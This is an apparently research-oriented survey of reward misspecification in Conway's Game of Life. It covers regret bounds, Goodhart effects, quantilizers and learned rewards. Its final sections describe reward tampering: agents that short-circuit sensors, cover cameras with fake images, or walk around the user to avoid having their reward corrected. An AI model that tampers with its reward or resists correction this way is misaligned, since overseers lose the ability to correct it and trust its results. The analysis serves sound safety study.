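The designer can avoid forecasting by rewarding the agent at every step for which the block exists. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, all steps after the first hundred together carry less than 0.003% of the total weight. Undecidability is therefore an obstacle to rewarding a board's ultimate fate, but it hardly matters for an ordinary discounted reward. If the designer cares about the distant future, however, the discounted reward replaces the intended goal with a more convenient one.

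In the 1990s, Jarkko Kari proved a broader theorem about the limit sets of cellular automata. An automaton's limit set contains the configurations that can still occur after any number of steps, however large. A property is trivial if the limit sets of all automata have it or none do. For any non-trivial property, Kari proved that no program can take the rule of an arbitrary automaton and decide whether its limit set has that property. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (2010) extends this result to automata with a fixed number of states per cell. The only exception there is whether every configuration can occur, which is decidable in one dimension.

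*Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (2021) proves a similar result for the configurations that typical starting points lead to, and the proof again relies on Turing's. For any computer program, it constructs an automaton that settles into a single colour if the program finishes and otherwise behaves in the long run like another chosen automaton. Anyone who could always tell these two outcomes apart could also tell which programs finish.

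These theorems rule out a program that takes any rule and determines whether that rule's worlds can sustain some kind of order forever. Life is a single rule, so someone might still prove that its limit set has a particular property.

### What counts as the same glider

Most goals that people care about concern objects, but the rules of Life are defined only in terms of cells. A program can recognise a glider by its shape if it also checks for a margin of dead cells, because the same five cells inside a larger mass may never travel anywhere. It is harder to tell whether gliders seen at different times are the same one. When a Snark turns a glider through 90 degrees, the glider's shape disappears for a while before a glider emerges in the new direction. The rules of Life don't determine whether the original glider has turned or a second has replaced it, so a designer who bases reward on how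 long each glider lasts must decide.

Larger objects have no convenient template. Enthusiasts have built a processor in Life that runs Tetris and covers about 2.9 million by 10.3 million cells. Changing one cell might break it or make no difference, so the designer would need to know what makes a pattern a working processor. In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar observe that Life has no built-in boundary between an agent made of cells and its surroundings, so they have to define an operation that places an agent in an environment before they can ask what the same agent would do elsewhere.

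In a 2022 post, Paul Christiano suggested another way to identify a glider, by what it causes. *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* lists the post among earlier uses of Life. He imagines scientists who don't know the Life rule and see only two sensors, 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each sensor fires on 0.1% of steps. If they were independent, the second would fire exactly 100 steps after the first on 0.0001% of steps, but it does so on 0.01%. The scientists train a model to predict the readings and look inside it for an explanation of the excess. The explanation is that five cells sometimes form a glider near the first sensor, and the glider travels to the second if nothing gets in its way. To classify a new case, the scientists check whether the events in the explanation took place, so they never have to describe the glider's shape.

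This explanation also covers how gliders usually form, which is by chance at the start. If a gun instead fires a glider past both sensors, the method may therefore report an anomaly, although any observer would call it a glider. Christiano considered defining the glider as the latest common cause of both readings, which would leave out how the glider formed. He also considered accepting any new case in which every explanation of the two separate readings also accounts for their connection. He was unsure whether this second idea would work, because someone can tailor an explanation to exclude almost any new case.

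If an AI system identified strawberries in this way, an atom-by-atom copy of a strawberry would not count as one, because it would have the wrong history. This is odd, but he came to think it was correct, since he would not want a machine to move him somewhere by killing him and building a replica. A designer who counts gliders by shape would instead be content if the agent destroyed every glider and made identical ones elsewhere.

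A designer who can see the whole board doesn't need Christiano's method for gliders. It would be more useful for something that people can recognise by its effects but cannot describe cell by cell. But to apply it to flourishing, the scientists would need examples of flourishing in Life and some regularity in them to explain, and nobody has agreed on any.

### Complex values or unsettled ones

Turing completeness strengthens Kokotajlo's case that value is too complex for a simple formula, even on a grid. A large enough board can hold a simulation of anything a computer can simulate. Philosophers disagree about whether simulated people would matter morally. If such people do matter, a formula that scores every possible board correctly has to account for how well their lives are going. It would be at least as complicated as a formula for the real world.

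This argument doesn't work for small boards. A designer could grade each of the 102 different nine-cell boards from 0 to 9, and those grades would be a complete table of what each state is worth, so complexity can't be the obstacle there. Most people would still struggle to fill in the table, because they have no idea whether a block is flourishing more than a blinker.

Another explanation may be that people's preferences about such worlds are not settled enough to write down. The discussion in *What would flourishing look like in Conway's Game of Life* gives this some support. One participant worried that rewarding distinct states would produce boring disorder, but stopped worrying after playing with the game. Kokotajlo began with a score that rose with every copy of a good pattern, then later decided that he didn't want the universe tiled with anything and that a handful of copies was enough.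 He thought he would be most pleased by a pattern that spirals outward until it has created every stable structure, but immediately revised this to most of them, leaving out a category of bad ones.

Defenders of the complexity view can reply that Kokotajlo was discovering what he had valued all along. His revisions fit either explanation. A better test would show people the same pairs of boards several times, weeks apart and in different orders. Stable answers that no short formula could predict would point to complex values, while answers that changed with the order would suggest that people had few settled preferences yet to discover.

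Unsettled preferences violate the completeness condition. Bowling and colleagues point out that having no view about two options is different from liking them equally, as someone may like an apple and a banana. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that expressing a goal as a reward forces it to satisfy all five conditions, which rules out values that cannot be compared. On the nine-cell board, the designer has to assign a number to both the block and the blinker, even without a view on which is better.

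Gaps in the designer's preferences allow more rewards that contradict none of them, but the designer may still dislike the result. Suppose the designer is sure only that a blinker is better than an empty board. A reward can then assign any value to the block without contradicting that preference, and the agent might fill the world with blocks, to the designer's dismay. If the designer's values were complex but settled, the reward was gameable from the start and the designer failed to notice. If the dismay is a new preference, the reward contradicted nothing when the designer wrote it, and the designer could not have found the mistake then by being more careful.

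The two explanations call for different remedies. A designer with complex values needs a better way to record them, perhaps by training a model on many judgements, while one with unsettled values needs to be able to change the reward after seeing what it produces. Raemon went further, suggesting that moral value lies partly in working out what is valuable, and he was not sure there would be as much point in having it if he knew exactly what it was. If he is right, any reward fixed in advance will leave out part of what the designer cares about.

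## How much is lost by optimising a reward that is nearly right?

If any reward fixed in advance leaves something out, a designer who has to use one needs to know how much the omission will reduce the true return. The definition of gameability ignores the size of a reversal, so it can't be used to measure this loss. Skalse and colleagues concluded from their impossibility theorem that designers have to prevent gaming in practice by restricting an agent's policies or limiting how hard it optimises. Much of the later work is therefore about how far the true return falls when an agent optimises the proxy, and which limits keep that fall small.

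The loss is usually measured as regret, the gap between the best possible true return and the trained agent's true return. There is a simple bound on regret if the proxy reward is within c of the true reward for every state and action. With discount factor γ, these errors add up to at most c/(1 − γ) over a whole run. The proxy can overrate the policy that maximises it by that much and underrate the best policy by the same amount, so the regret is at most 2c/(1 − γ). With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2 points.

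This bound is useless for the proxies in earlier sections. On the nine-cell board, the proxy counted live cells and the true reward counted changes. The ship, a still life of six cells, earns 6 per step under the proxy and 0 under the true reward. So c is at least 6 and the bound is at least 120, although no policy on that board can earn more than 90. *Correlated Proxies* finds the same problem in larger environments, where proxies are often very wrong in a few states. A useful bound therefore needs an assumption about how the proxy differs from the true reward.

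### When the reward leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a proxy reward that omits some of what a person cares about. The person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The robot's reward includes only J of them, where J is less than L. The first theorem is that if the world converges to a stable state as the robot optimises, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that its reward includes.

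In the main example, a robot ranks posts on a website. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the reward includes only revenue and quality. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. As the robot shifts resources from diversity and well-being to revenue and quality, keeping each pair equal, the total rises to 20 when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 when revenue and quality reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero.

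The second theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward eventually makes the person's total value arbitrarily low. Roughly, pushing the attributes far enough in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and some attribute the reward omits must be able to fall very far. Suppose that keeping two attributes at levels x and y uses eˣ + eʸ units of a resource, and the world has 20 units. The person values x + y, which is at most 4.6, when both are 2.3. A robot rewarded only for x lowers y to free resources. If y can fall to −10, x rises to about 3 and the total is about −7. If y can fall to −100, x is still about 3 and the total drops to about −97.

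Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also count the website as a case of this theorem, but the loss there is limited. Pushing diversity below zero would increase its square and use up resources, so the robot stops at zero.

The possible loss is also limited on a finite Life board. The worst an agent can do to SafeLife's green patterns is erase them, so the loss can't exceed what those patterns were worth. The first theorem still suggests what to expect, because space on the board is scarce. A reward for lasting density gives the agent a reason to replace anything that contributes fewer live cells than something else could in the same space, however much the designer values it.

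Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two repairs. The first is to hold constant every attribute the reward leaves out. If the robot can do this, and the reward weighs the other attributes correctly, every gain in reward is a real gain. SafeLife's penalty for changed cells was a crude attempt at this. The second is to keep changing the reward. The designer rewards the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources, and replaces the reward before that stops being true. On the website, this means rewarding revenue and quality until all four attributes are level, then switching the robot off. The second repair is guaranteed to work only if the robot wastes nothing and never changes the world faster than the designer can respond. A wasteful robot could destroy any amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

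### Effort that nobody measures

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar conclusion by adapting an economic model of employees whose pay depends on only part of their work. An agent divides a budget of effort B among N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers K. Dimension i has true weight wᵢ and, if the evaluation covers it, reward weight rᵢ. The agent behaves as if the weights were

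λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a measured dimension, and
(1 − λ)wᵢ for an unmeasured one.

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aims, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang prove that the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension, and that the total true value is always below the best possible.

Take two dimensions with true weights of 1, only the first of which is measured, with a reward weight of 1. Let quality be the square root of effort and the budget be 100. The best split is equal. The agent's split depends on λ:

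| λ | Measured effort | Unmeasured effort | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 23% |

Even an agent that ignored the second dimension would lose only 29%, because the effort it moved elsewhere would still produce something of value. So when neglect is inevitable, the loss may not be disastrous.

The example also contradicts the paper's corollary that a measured dimension gets too little effort when its reward weight is below its true weight. If the reward weight falls to 0.5 and λ is 0.5, the measured dimension still gets 69 units of effort, well above the ideal 50. With only two dimensions, any effort the agent takes from one has to go to the other.

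Wang and Huang say that no alignment researcher should deny their axioms. The three that matter for this result are that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation misses some of them, and that effort is limited. These three don't imply that the agent neglects the dimensions the evaluation misses. That follows from the formula for the weights, which Wang and Huang introduce as a separate assumption about behaviour, and which is much stronger than their axiom that the agent responds to evaluation. The model also assumes that effort on one dimension contributes nothing to another, though they accept that overlap would reduce the distortion. In Life the overlap can be large, since the Venetian blinds earn the maximum reward for change while staying half full.

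They also argue that an evaluator with a single score covers only one dimension, however sophisticated it is. This can't be right in general, because the true reward is itself a single number, and an agent that maximises it neglects no dimension. A single score can cover every dimension if it gives each its proper weight.

Wang and Huang's second result concerns agents with tools. If T tools interact in pairs, they assume that the number of quality dimensions grows roughly with T², so an evaluation whose coverage grows only in proportion to T covers a share that shrinks towards zero as T grows. If every pair adds a dimension, ten tools give at least 55 dimensions and a hundred give at least 5,050. They conclude that gaming gets worse without limit, but the loss also depends on how much people care about the unmeasured dimensions. Wang and Huang accept that their model doesn't apply when the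 evaluation covers everything. In a small grid, the actions are fixed and a program can measure any property of the board that the designer can define, so the difficulty is knowing what to measure.

### Why the true reward rises and then falls

On the website, the total rose before it fell. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this pattern geometrically. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. The paper uses the picture in which each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts and each reward is a direction.

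The agent that chooses between a best, a middle and a worst place, with true rewards of 10, 4 and 1, can illustrate it. Suppose the proxy pays 1, 1.2 and 0, so it slightly overrates the middle place. The agent starts by dividing its time equally and always changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

| Stage | Best | Middle | Worst | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
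| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.73 | 5.0 |
| No time left in the worst place | 45% | 55% | 0% | 1.11 | 6.7 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.20 | 4.0 |

At first, the agent raises both rewards by spending less time in the worst place. Once it spends no time there, the optimisation path has reached the edge of the set of possible policies and has to turn. The agent can then raise the proxy only by moving time from the place with the highest true reward to the middle one. In general, if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°, optimising the proxy always raises the true reward until the first turn. After each later turn, the true reward may start to fall, and the risk grows as the path continues.

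Researchers ran 30,400 tests on small grids, trees and randomly generated worlds with up to 512 states. In 19.3% of the tests, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy more strongly. That figure counts drops of any size. Each proxy was a blend of the true reward and a second random reward, so proxies that people design may go wrong more or less often.

The researchers also derived a rule for when to stop training. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop at the first step where

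gain in proxy return ÷ distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow,

with distance measured in visit counts and the arrow restricted to directions in which policies can differ. Below this threshold, some reward within the angle θ of the proxy would be lower after the step. In the example, the angle is about 50° and the threshold is 0.69. The first stretch gains 0.91 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.14, so the rule stops at the edge, with a true reward of 6.7.

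The rule prevented a fall in the true reward in every test, but on average it gave up about 10% of that reward in random worlds, 30% on plain grids and 44% on grids with a cliff. The angle measures how wrong the proxy is but not in which direction, so the rule can stop the agent even when continuing would help. If the proxy in the example had given 1.2 for the best place and 1 for the middle one, the agent would have reached the edge with a true reward of 7.3, and continuing would have raised it to 10. The second stretch would still have gained only 0.14 per unit, below the threshold of 0.48 for an angle of 32°, so the rule would have stopped the agent at the edge.

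A designer who knows a world's rules can calculate visit counts exactly, at least when there are few states, but the angle still depends on the true reward. The researchers suggest estimating it from expert judgements of a sample of outcomes, which a designer can do if they can judge boards but can't state a rule for them.

### Staying close to familiar behaviour

Another approach is to limit where the agent goes instead of how long it trains. *Correlated Proxies* assumes that designers choose proxies that make sense for ordinary behaviour, which a base policy represents. The correlation r between the proxy and the true reward, measured over what the base policy visits, must be above zero. The proxy is hackable if some policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. A proxy can therefore misorder any number of policies and still not be hackable, provided that maximising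 it earns at least as much true reward as the base policy does.

The guarantee uses three quantities. Let p be the policy's gain in average proxy reward over the base policy, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. Let t be the same for the true reward. Let χ² measure how far the policy's visits differ from the base policy's:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)²/μ_base(s, a) − 1,

where μ(s, a) is the share of discounted time spent taking action a in state s. Then

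t ≥ (1/r)[p − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

The designer can't observe t but can train the agent to raise the right-hand side, by rewarding the proxy and penalising χ. If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward must have improved. The penalty grows as the correlation weakens.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* asks what the worst true reward with correlation r would be, and trains the agent against that. Its guarantee is

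t ≥ rp − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − p²).

Both bounds are easy to check on the three places. Let the base policy choose a place at random, which earns 5, and let the proxy be the original one, which pays 1, 1 and 0. The correlation is 0.76. Three policies then earn the maximum proxy reward, among others:

| Policy | Actual change in true reward | Guarantee in *Correlated Proxies* | Guarantee in *Robust Optimization* |
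|---|---|---|---|
| Half best, half middle | +2 | +1.2 | +2 |
| Always middle | −1 | −1.1 | −1 |
| Always best | +5 | −1.1 | −1 |

The proxy is hackable, since an agent that always chooses the middle place maximises it and earns 4. The penalty for departing from the base policy makes the even split the best policy, because it is the closest to the base policy among those that maximise the proxy. The penalty also rules out always choosing the best place, which is as far from the base policy as always choosing the middle one.

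The newer bound is exact for the first two policies, but it doesn't certify any policies that the older one misses. For any policy that gains proxy reward, both bounds are positive exactly when p² exceeds (1 − r²)χ². The newer bound's advantages are a larger guaranteed gain and a training target that accounts for the worst case. In five environments, agents trained on this target had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the original penalty.

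The original method's toy test was the gridworld with the sprinkler that the proxy wrongly rewards. These are the median true rewards:

| Training | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | 5.86 |
| Proxy alone | 2.35 |
| Proxy with a charge for unusual action probabilities | 6.24 |
| Proxy with a charge for unusual visits | 9.17 |
| True reward | 8.54 |

Language-model developers usually penalise unusual action probabilities. That works less well here because a small change in how a robot acts in one square can take it to different parts of the grid. The best result beat training on the true reward, presumably because the agent trained on the true reward didn't find the best policy. But the researchers tried several sizes of penalty and reported the one that gave the highest true reward. A designer without access to the true reward could not choose the penalty in the same way.

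Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimisation more directly. A quantilizer ranks the base policy's possible choices by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. No choice becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under the base policy, so the expected amount of any kind of harm increases by at most a factor of 1/q. A quantilizer that uses the top 1% can make a rare disaster at most 100 times as likely. In the three-place example, a quantilizer that uses the top two thirds splits its choices evenly between the best and middle places, the same split the penalty gives.

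All of these guarantees depend on the base policy. On the nine-cell board, a base policy of leaving a blinker alone visits only two boards. If another policy visits a third, χ² becomes infinite and the guarantee no longer applies. A base policy that sometimes flips cells at random avoids this. With only 512 boards, a computer could then calculate χ² exactly, whereas *Correlated Proxies* has to train a neural network to estimate it. Someone still has to judge how well the proxy correlates with the true reward, and that correlation holds only for the boards that the base policy usually visits.

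### Rewards learned from judgements

A designer who can judge outcomes but can't write a rule for them may train a model to predict those judgements. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model with low average error on its data can still produce a policy with large regret, mainly because optimisation changes which states the agent visits.

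Suppose 1% of the data come from the worst of the three places and the rest come equally from the best and middle places. The learned model is right about the best and middle places but assigns the worst a reward of 11 instead of 1. Its average error is only 0.1, but an agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the worst place and stays there, so its regret is 9, the largest possible.

An average error below 0.09 would have prevented this, since the model would need a total error of at least 9 to rank the worst place above the best. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* likewise shows that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret. But the threshold depends on the data, and would be 0.009 if only 0.1% of the data came from the worst place.

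The nine-cell board has 5,120 pairs of board state and action. If the data covered them equally, the average error could be as low as 0.00002 even with an error of 0.1 in one pair. On a board this small, checking every pair would be easier than relying on an average.

Feedback works better when it concentrates on what the agent exploits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* keeps the designer's proxy reward and learns a correction to add to it. People compare runs by an agent trained on the current reward with runs by a reference policy. The method discourages corrections where the proxy ranks a pair of runs correctly, and where the ranking is wrong, it is biased towards lowering the reward for the rejected run rather than raising it for the preferred one. Both biases fade during training, in case the assumption behind them is wrong.

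That assumption is that most harmful proxies overrate some behaviour. Overrating is easier to repair than underrating. Suppose a trained agent maximises a proxy that never underrates anything, and corrections have made the proxy accurate for everything the agent does. The agent's true return then equals its proxy return. That is at least as high as the proxy return of the truly optimal policy, which is at least as high as that policy's true return. The agent is therefore optimal, even if the proxy is still wrong about behaviour the agent never tries. If the proxy underrates some behaviour, the agent may never try it and nobody will see the mistake.

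When the designer wants change, a count of live cells overrates still lifes and underrates a blinker, giving it 3 points per step instead of 4. If the reference policy leaves the blinker alone, the comparisons will include it, so people can correct both errors. A moving pattern that neither policy produces could remain underrated. *Repairing Reward Functions* addresses this by adding wider exploration. For finite worlds, it proves that this version's total regret matches an earlier method's up to a constant factor, provided that the true return is a weighted sum of known features. A known rulebook supplies the finite world that the proof requires, but the designer still has to know the features.

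### How much checking a large world needs

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, treats the problem as one of reaching agreement. A person and an AI system start with different beliefs about a task with D possible states. They exchange messages until their estimates of its expected value differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. For one task and two parties, Nayebi proves that the number of messages they need is at most of order

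D + 1/(ε²δ²).

With ε and δ both at 0.1, the second term is 10,000. D is only 512 on the nine-cell board, but on an 8 × 8 board D is 1.8 × 10¹⁹ and the second term hardly matters. The formula gives orders of growth rather than exact message counts, and it is an upper limit, so it doesn't show that agreement must take that long. Nayebi cites an earlier result that if the two parties start with the same prior beliefs, the number of messages doesn't depend on D. Separate lower bounds show that a large number of messages is unavoidable when there are very many tasks or parties.

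The AAAI 2026 version of the paper goes further, concluding that reward hacking is inevitable for agents with limited computation in large state spaces, because a limited number of samples will miss rare states with large losses. A billion random samples would cover only about one in 18 billion of the possible 8 × 8 boards. On the nine-cell board, however, 5,000 random samples have only about a 3% chance of missing any of the 512 states, and a designer can list them all.

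However, a short rule can give the right reward even for boards that nobody has checked. Sampling is a problem when no short rule fits the goal, or when nobody knows whether one does. Even then, an error in an unchecked state does no harm if the agent never reaches that state. Inevitability in this sense therefore allows for a small loss, though it does rule out proving safety by uniform sampling. Nayebi's suggestions for making agreement easier include keeping the task space from growing, as a toy world does.

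### When is a loss a catastrophe?

Regret compares an agent with the best possible one, so an agent can have high regret and still be useful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, want a measure that separates suboptimal performance from disastrous performance. Some researchers, including Fluri and colleagues, divide regret by the difference between the best and worst possible returns. Marklund and colleagues object that the worst return is what a malicious agent would achieve, while the usual worry is about an agent that does damage while pursuing another goal. They also note that comparing an agent with a base policy, as *Correlated Proxies* does, gives a threshold but no scale.

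They use two other reference points. The baseline value V₀ is what the designer would get without the agent. The orthogonal value V⊥ is the value of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. To make this precise, they use the simplest probability distribution over sequences, meaning the one with the shortest program. Performance V is then η-catastrophic if

V ≤ ηV⊥ + (1 − η)V₀,

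where η is between 0 and 1. At η = 0, the agent is no better than having no agent. At η = 1, it has undone everything that made the designer's world better than an arbitrary one.

Marklund and colleagues' worked example is a 48 × 48 grid with one square that the designer wants to be near and another that the designer wants to avoid. People have already brought the world fairly close to the good square and would keep improving it without an agent. With γ = 0.9, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent that scores 7 does slight harm, while one that scores 3.9 undoes half of what people achieved. Marklund and colleagues concede that nobody would intuitively call any path through this grid a catastrophe.

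Their argument that the definition captures real disasters uses the video game Minecraft, where a player may spend a long time building a city. A very short program can make every block random or fill the world with air, but neither produces a city. A program that did would have to be longer, so it matters little which simple distribution is chosen.

The choice of simplest sequence matters a great deal on the nine-cell board. Suppose the designer wants change, so leaving the blinker alone is worth 40 and the agent that builds a block gets 4.8. If the simplest sequence is a permanently empty board, V⊥ is 0 and the agent has lost 88% of the baseline value. If it is a new random board at every step, the Life rule changes 3.07 cells per step on average and V⊥ is 30.7. The agent then does far worse than chance, and its performance is catastrophic at every value of η. Simple patterns can be valuable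 in a world this small, so a sequence chosen without regard to the designer's wishes may still satisfy them quite well.

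## What changes when the agent can alter its own reward signal?

In every world so far, software outside the board computed the reward, and the agent could change only the board. Suppose instead that the designer builds the reward device on a large Life board. The device sends the agent a glider whenever something good happens in one region, and the agent's reward is the number of gliders that arrive. Even if the device applies the true reward perfectly, the agent can build a Gosper gun aimed at the place where the gliders arrive. The agent then receives a glider every 30 generations, whatever happens in the region. Raising the measured reward by altering the process that produces or reports it is called reward tampering.

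### When the observed reward is wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) adds a corruption function to the standard model of an agent in a world. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the function turns into an observed reward, the only reward the agent sees. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward there. The model covers badly written rewards, faulty sensors and deliberate tampering because it records only the difference between the true and observed rewards.

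If any true reward and any corruption are possible, no agent can do well in every world. Suppose a robot has 100 steps to spend in the shower or the kitchen, and observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen. These observations may be correct, or the true rewards may be swapped. Staying in the shower has a regret of 0 in the first case and 100 in the second, and staying in the kitchen has the reverse. Splitting the time equally has a regret of 50 in both cases, and no plan has a lower worst-case regret.

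The general theorem states that every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. For the proof, take the world with the largest gap between the best and worst possible true totals over t steps, M and m. Its mirror image replaces each true reward r with 1 − r and adjusts the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns G in the first, it earns t − G in the mirror image, where the best possible total is t − m. Its two regrets are therefore

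M − G and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.

They add up to M − m, so at least one must be half of that or more.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between what the agent observes and what is true. A designer has to assume something about the errors. Assuming they are small everywhere would give the simple regret bound from the previous section, but the error in the shower is as large as it can be. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that at most q states are corrupt, and that the designer may have made certain states safe.

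Even if an agent can reach every state, stay wherever it likes and find plenty of good states, learning only from its observed reward can still leave it with an average regret per step as high as 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 25 such states, that is 0.96 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. After exploring, it settles on a favourite state, but the same observations also fit a world in which that state is the worst and another is the best. The agent has no way to find out which world it is in.

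### Second opinions and random choices

The robot has difficulty because it learns what the shower is worth only while standing in the shower. Suppose it could observe the value of both rooms from either room, and at most one room corrupts its observations. If it observed from both rooms that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1, it could be certain of those values, because they could be wrong only if both rooms were corrupt. If it could observe each room's value only from inside that room, it would be left with three possibilities: the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1, both are worth 0, or both are worth 1.

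In general, an agent can learn the true reward if it can get information about each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. In the second case, a majority vote must be right because corrupt states are always a minority of the sources. If three states may be corrupt, seven sources are enough. But the vote assumes that the agent cannot increase the number of corrupt states, and an agent that can rebuild its sensors might do so. Everitt and colleagues leave corruption that depends on the agent's actions as an open question.

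Without second opinions, random choice can help. The agent explores, picks at random among the states whose observed reward is at least δ, and stays there. This is a form of the quantilizer described in the previous section. If good states are plentiful, the right threshold guarantees an average true reward of at least

(1 − √(q/|S|))²,

where |S| is the number of states. With one corrupt state in a thousand, that is 0.94.

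Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. Between one and four goal tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. These are the average true rewards over 100 runs of a million steps:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
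| 2 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent nearly all its time on the corrupt tile and observed a reward of about 0.92. The quantilizer did much better when there were several goal tiles. All three thresholds admit only the goal tiles and the corrupt one, so picking evenly among them should earn about 0.45 with one goal, 0.60 with two and 0.72 with four. The results roughly match this for two and four goals. With one goal, the results for two of the three thresholds are far lower, so the program cannot have been picking evenly there. The guarantee would be 0.64 on a grid this size, but it doesn't apply because most of the tiles are nearly worthless.

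### Reasons to tamper

The corrupt-reward model doesn't explain when an agent would deliberately corrupt its reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies this with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can influence what. However capable an agent is, it can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to its reward. Even when there is such a path, the agent may not have a reason.

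Their example is a grid on which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds. The designer wants diamonds in a goal area and no rocks. One tile sets the reward for each diamond in the goal area, and another sets the reward for each rock. Each reward is either +1 or −1, and stepping on a tile flips its value. The values initially reward rocks and penalize diamonds, but passing through the user's square corrects both. A standard agent sets both values to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one diamond and two rocks there, it observes a reward of 3 per step, while the intended reward is −1.

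A repair that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2007 is for the agent to score all future states with the reward function it has now. If Θₜ stands for the values on the tiles at step t, and the agent is planning at step k, it maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

Flipping a tile no longer raises the score, because the new value doesn't enter into the calculation.

But the agent may still have a reason to *prevent* changes. If it foresees that a different reward function would change its later actions, it does best by its present function by keeping that function in place. On the grid, this agent walks around the user to avoid being corrected, and gathers rocks. The designer can instead build an agent that plans as though its present function will guide all its later actions. That agent has no reason to avoid the user or visit the tiles, so it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.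 However, it also has no reason to protect a good reward function from accidental changes.

The proof that this second agent has no reason to tamper assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. A reward device made of Life cells breaks this assumption because it takes up space and its live cells affect their neighbours. An agent rewarded for lasting density would have a reason to clear away a sparse device just to fill its space with stripes, even if it judged the result by its present reward function.

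Judging the future by the current reward function also doesn't help if that function receives false information. In another version of the grid, the reward depends on what the agent can see, and the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds over its camera lens. It covers its whole view, walks to the goal area and observes the highest possible reward. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead. To predict its future observations well, the agent has to keep track of where the real diamonds are, because it may later remove the pictures. The reward program must still interpret those beliefs correctly, or the agent may find beliefs that the program misinterprets.

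### Can a reward forbid tampering?

Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They note that a reward function could in principle prohibit all tampering, as long as the state includes the effects of tampering. On a Life board with a built-in reward device, the state includes every cell of the device, so a designer could write a rule that deducts points whenever those cells differ from their intended states.

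Such a rule would have to recognise every form of tampering. In the opening example, the gun does not touch the device, so the rule would also have to cover guns aimed at the receiver and anything else that could send a glider there. If the rule missed one form of tampering, it would be a gameable proxy, and the theorem on simplified rewards would apply to it.

The rule must also still be in force when the agent breaks it. Everitt and colleagues make this point about rewards that depend on the agent's whole history, which can detect tampering but can't penalise it once another reward function has replaced them. If the reward function deducts 100 points per step for tampering, an agent whose first move sets that penalty to zero never loses those points. An agent that scores the future with its present reward function would still count the penalty, so history-based rewards work better when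 combined with this way of scoring. Neither corrects a present reward function that doesn't match what the designer wants.

### Learning the reward while acting

A designer with unsettled preferences may want the agent to keep asking what the reward should be. The answers then become part of the reward signal, and the agent may be able to influence them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this influence. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's policy cannot change the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

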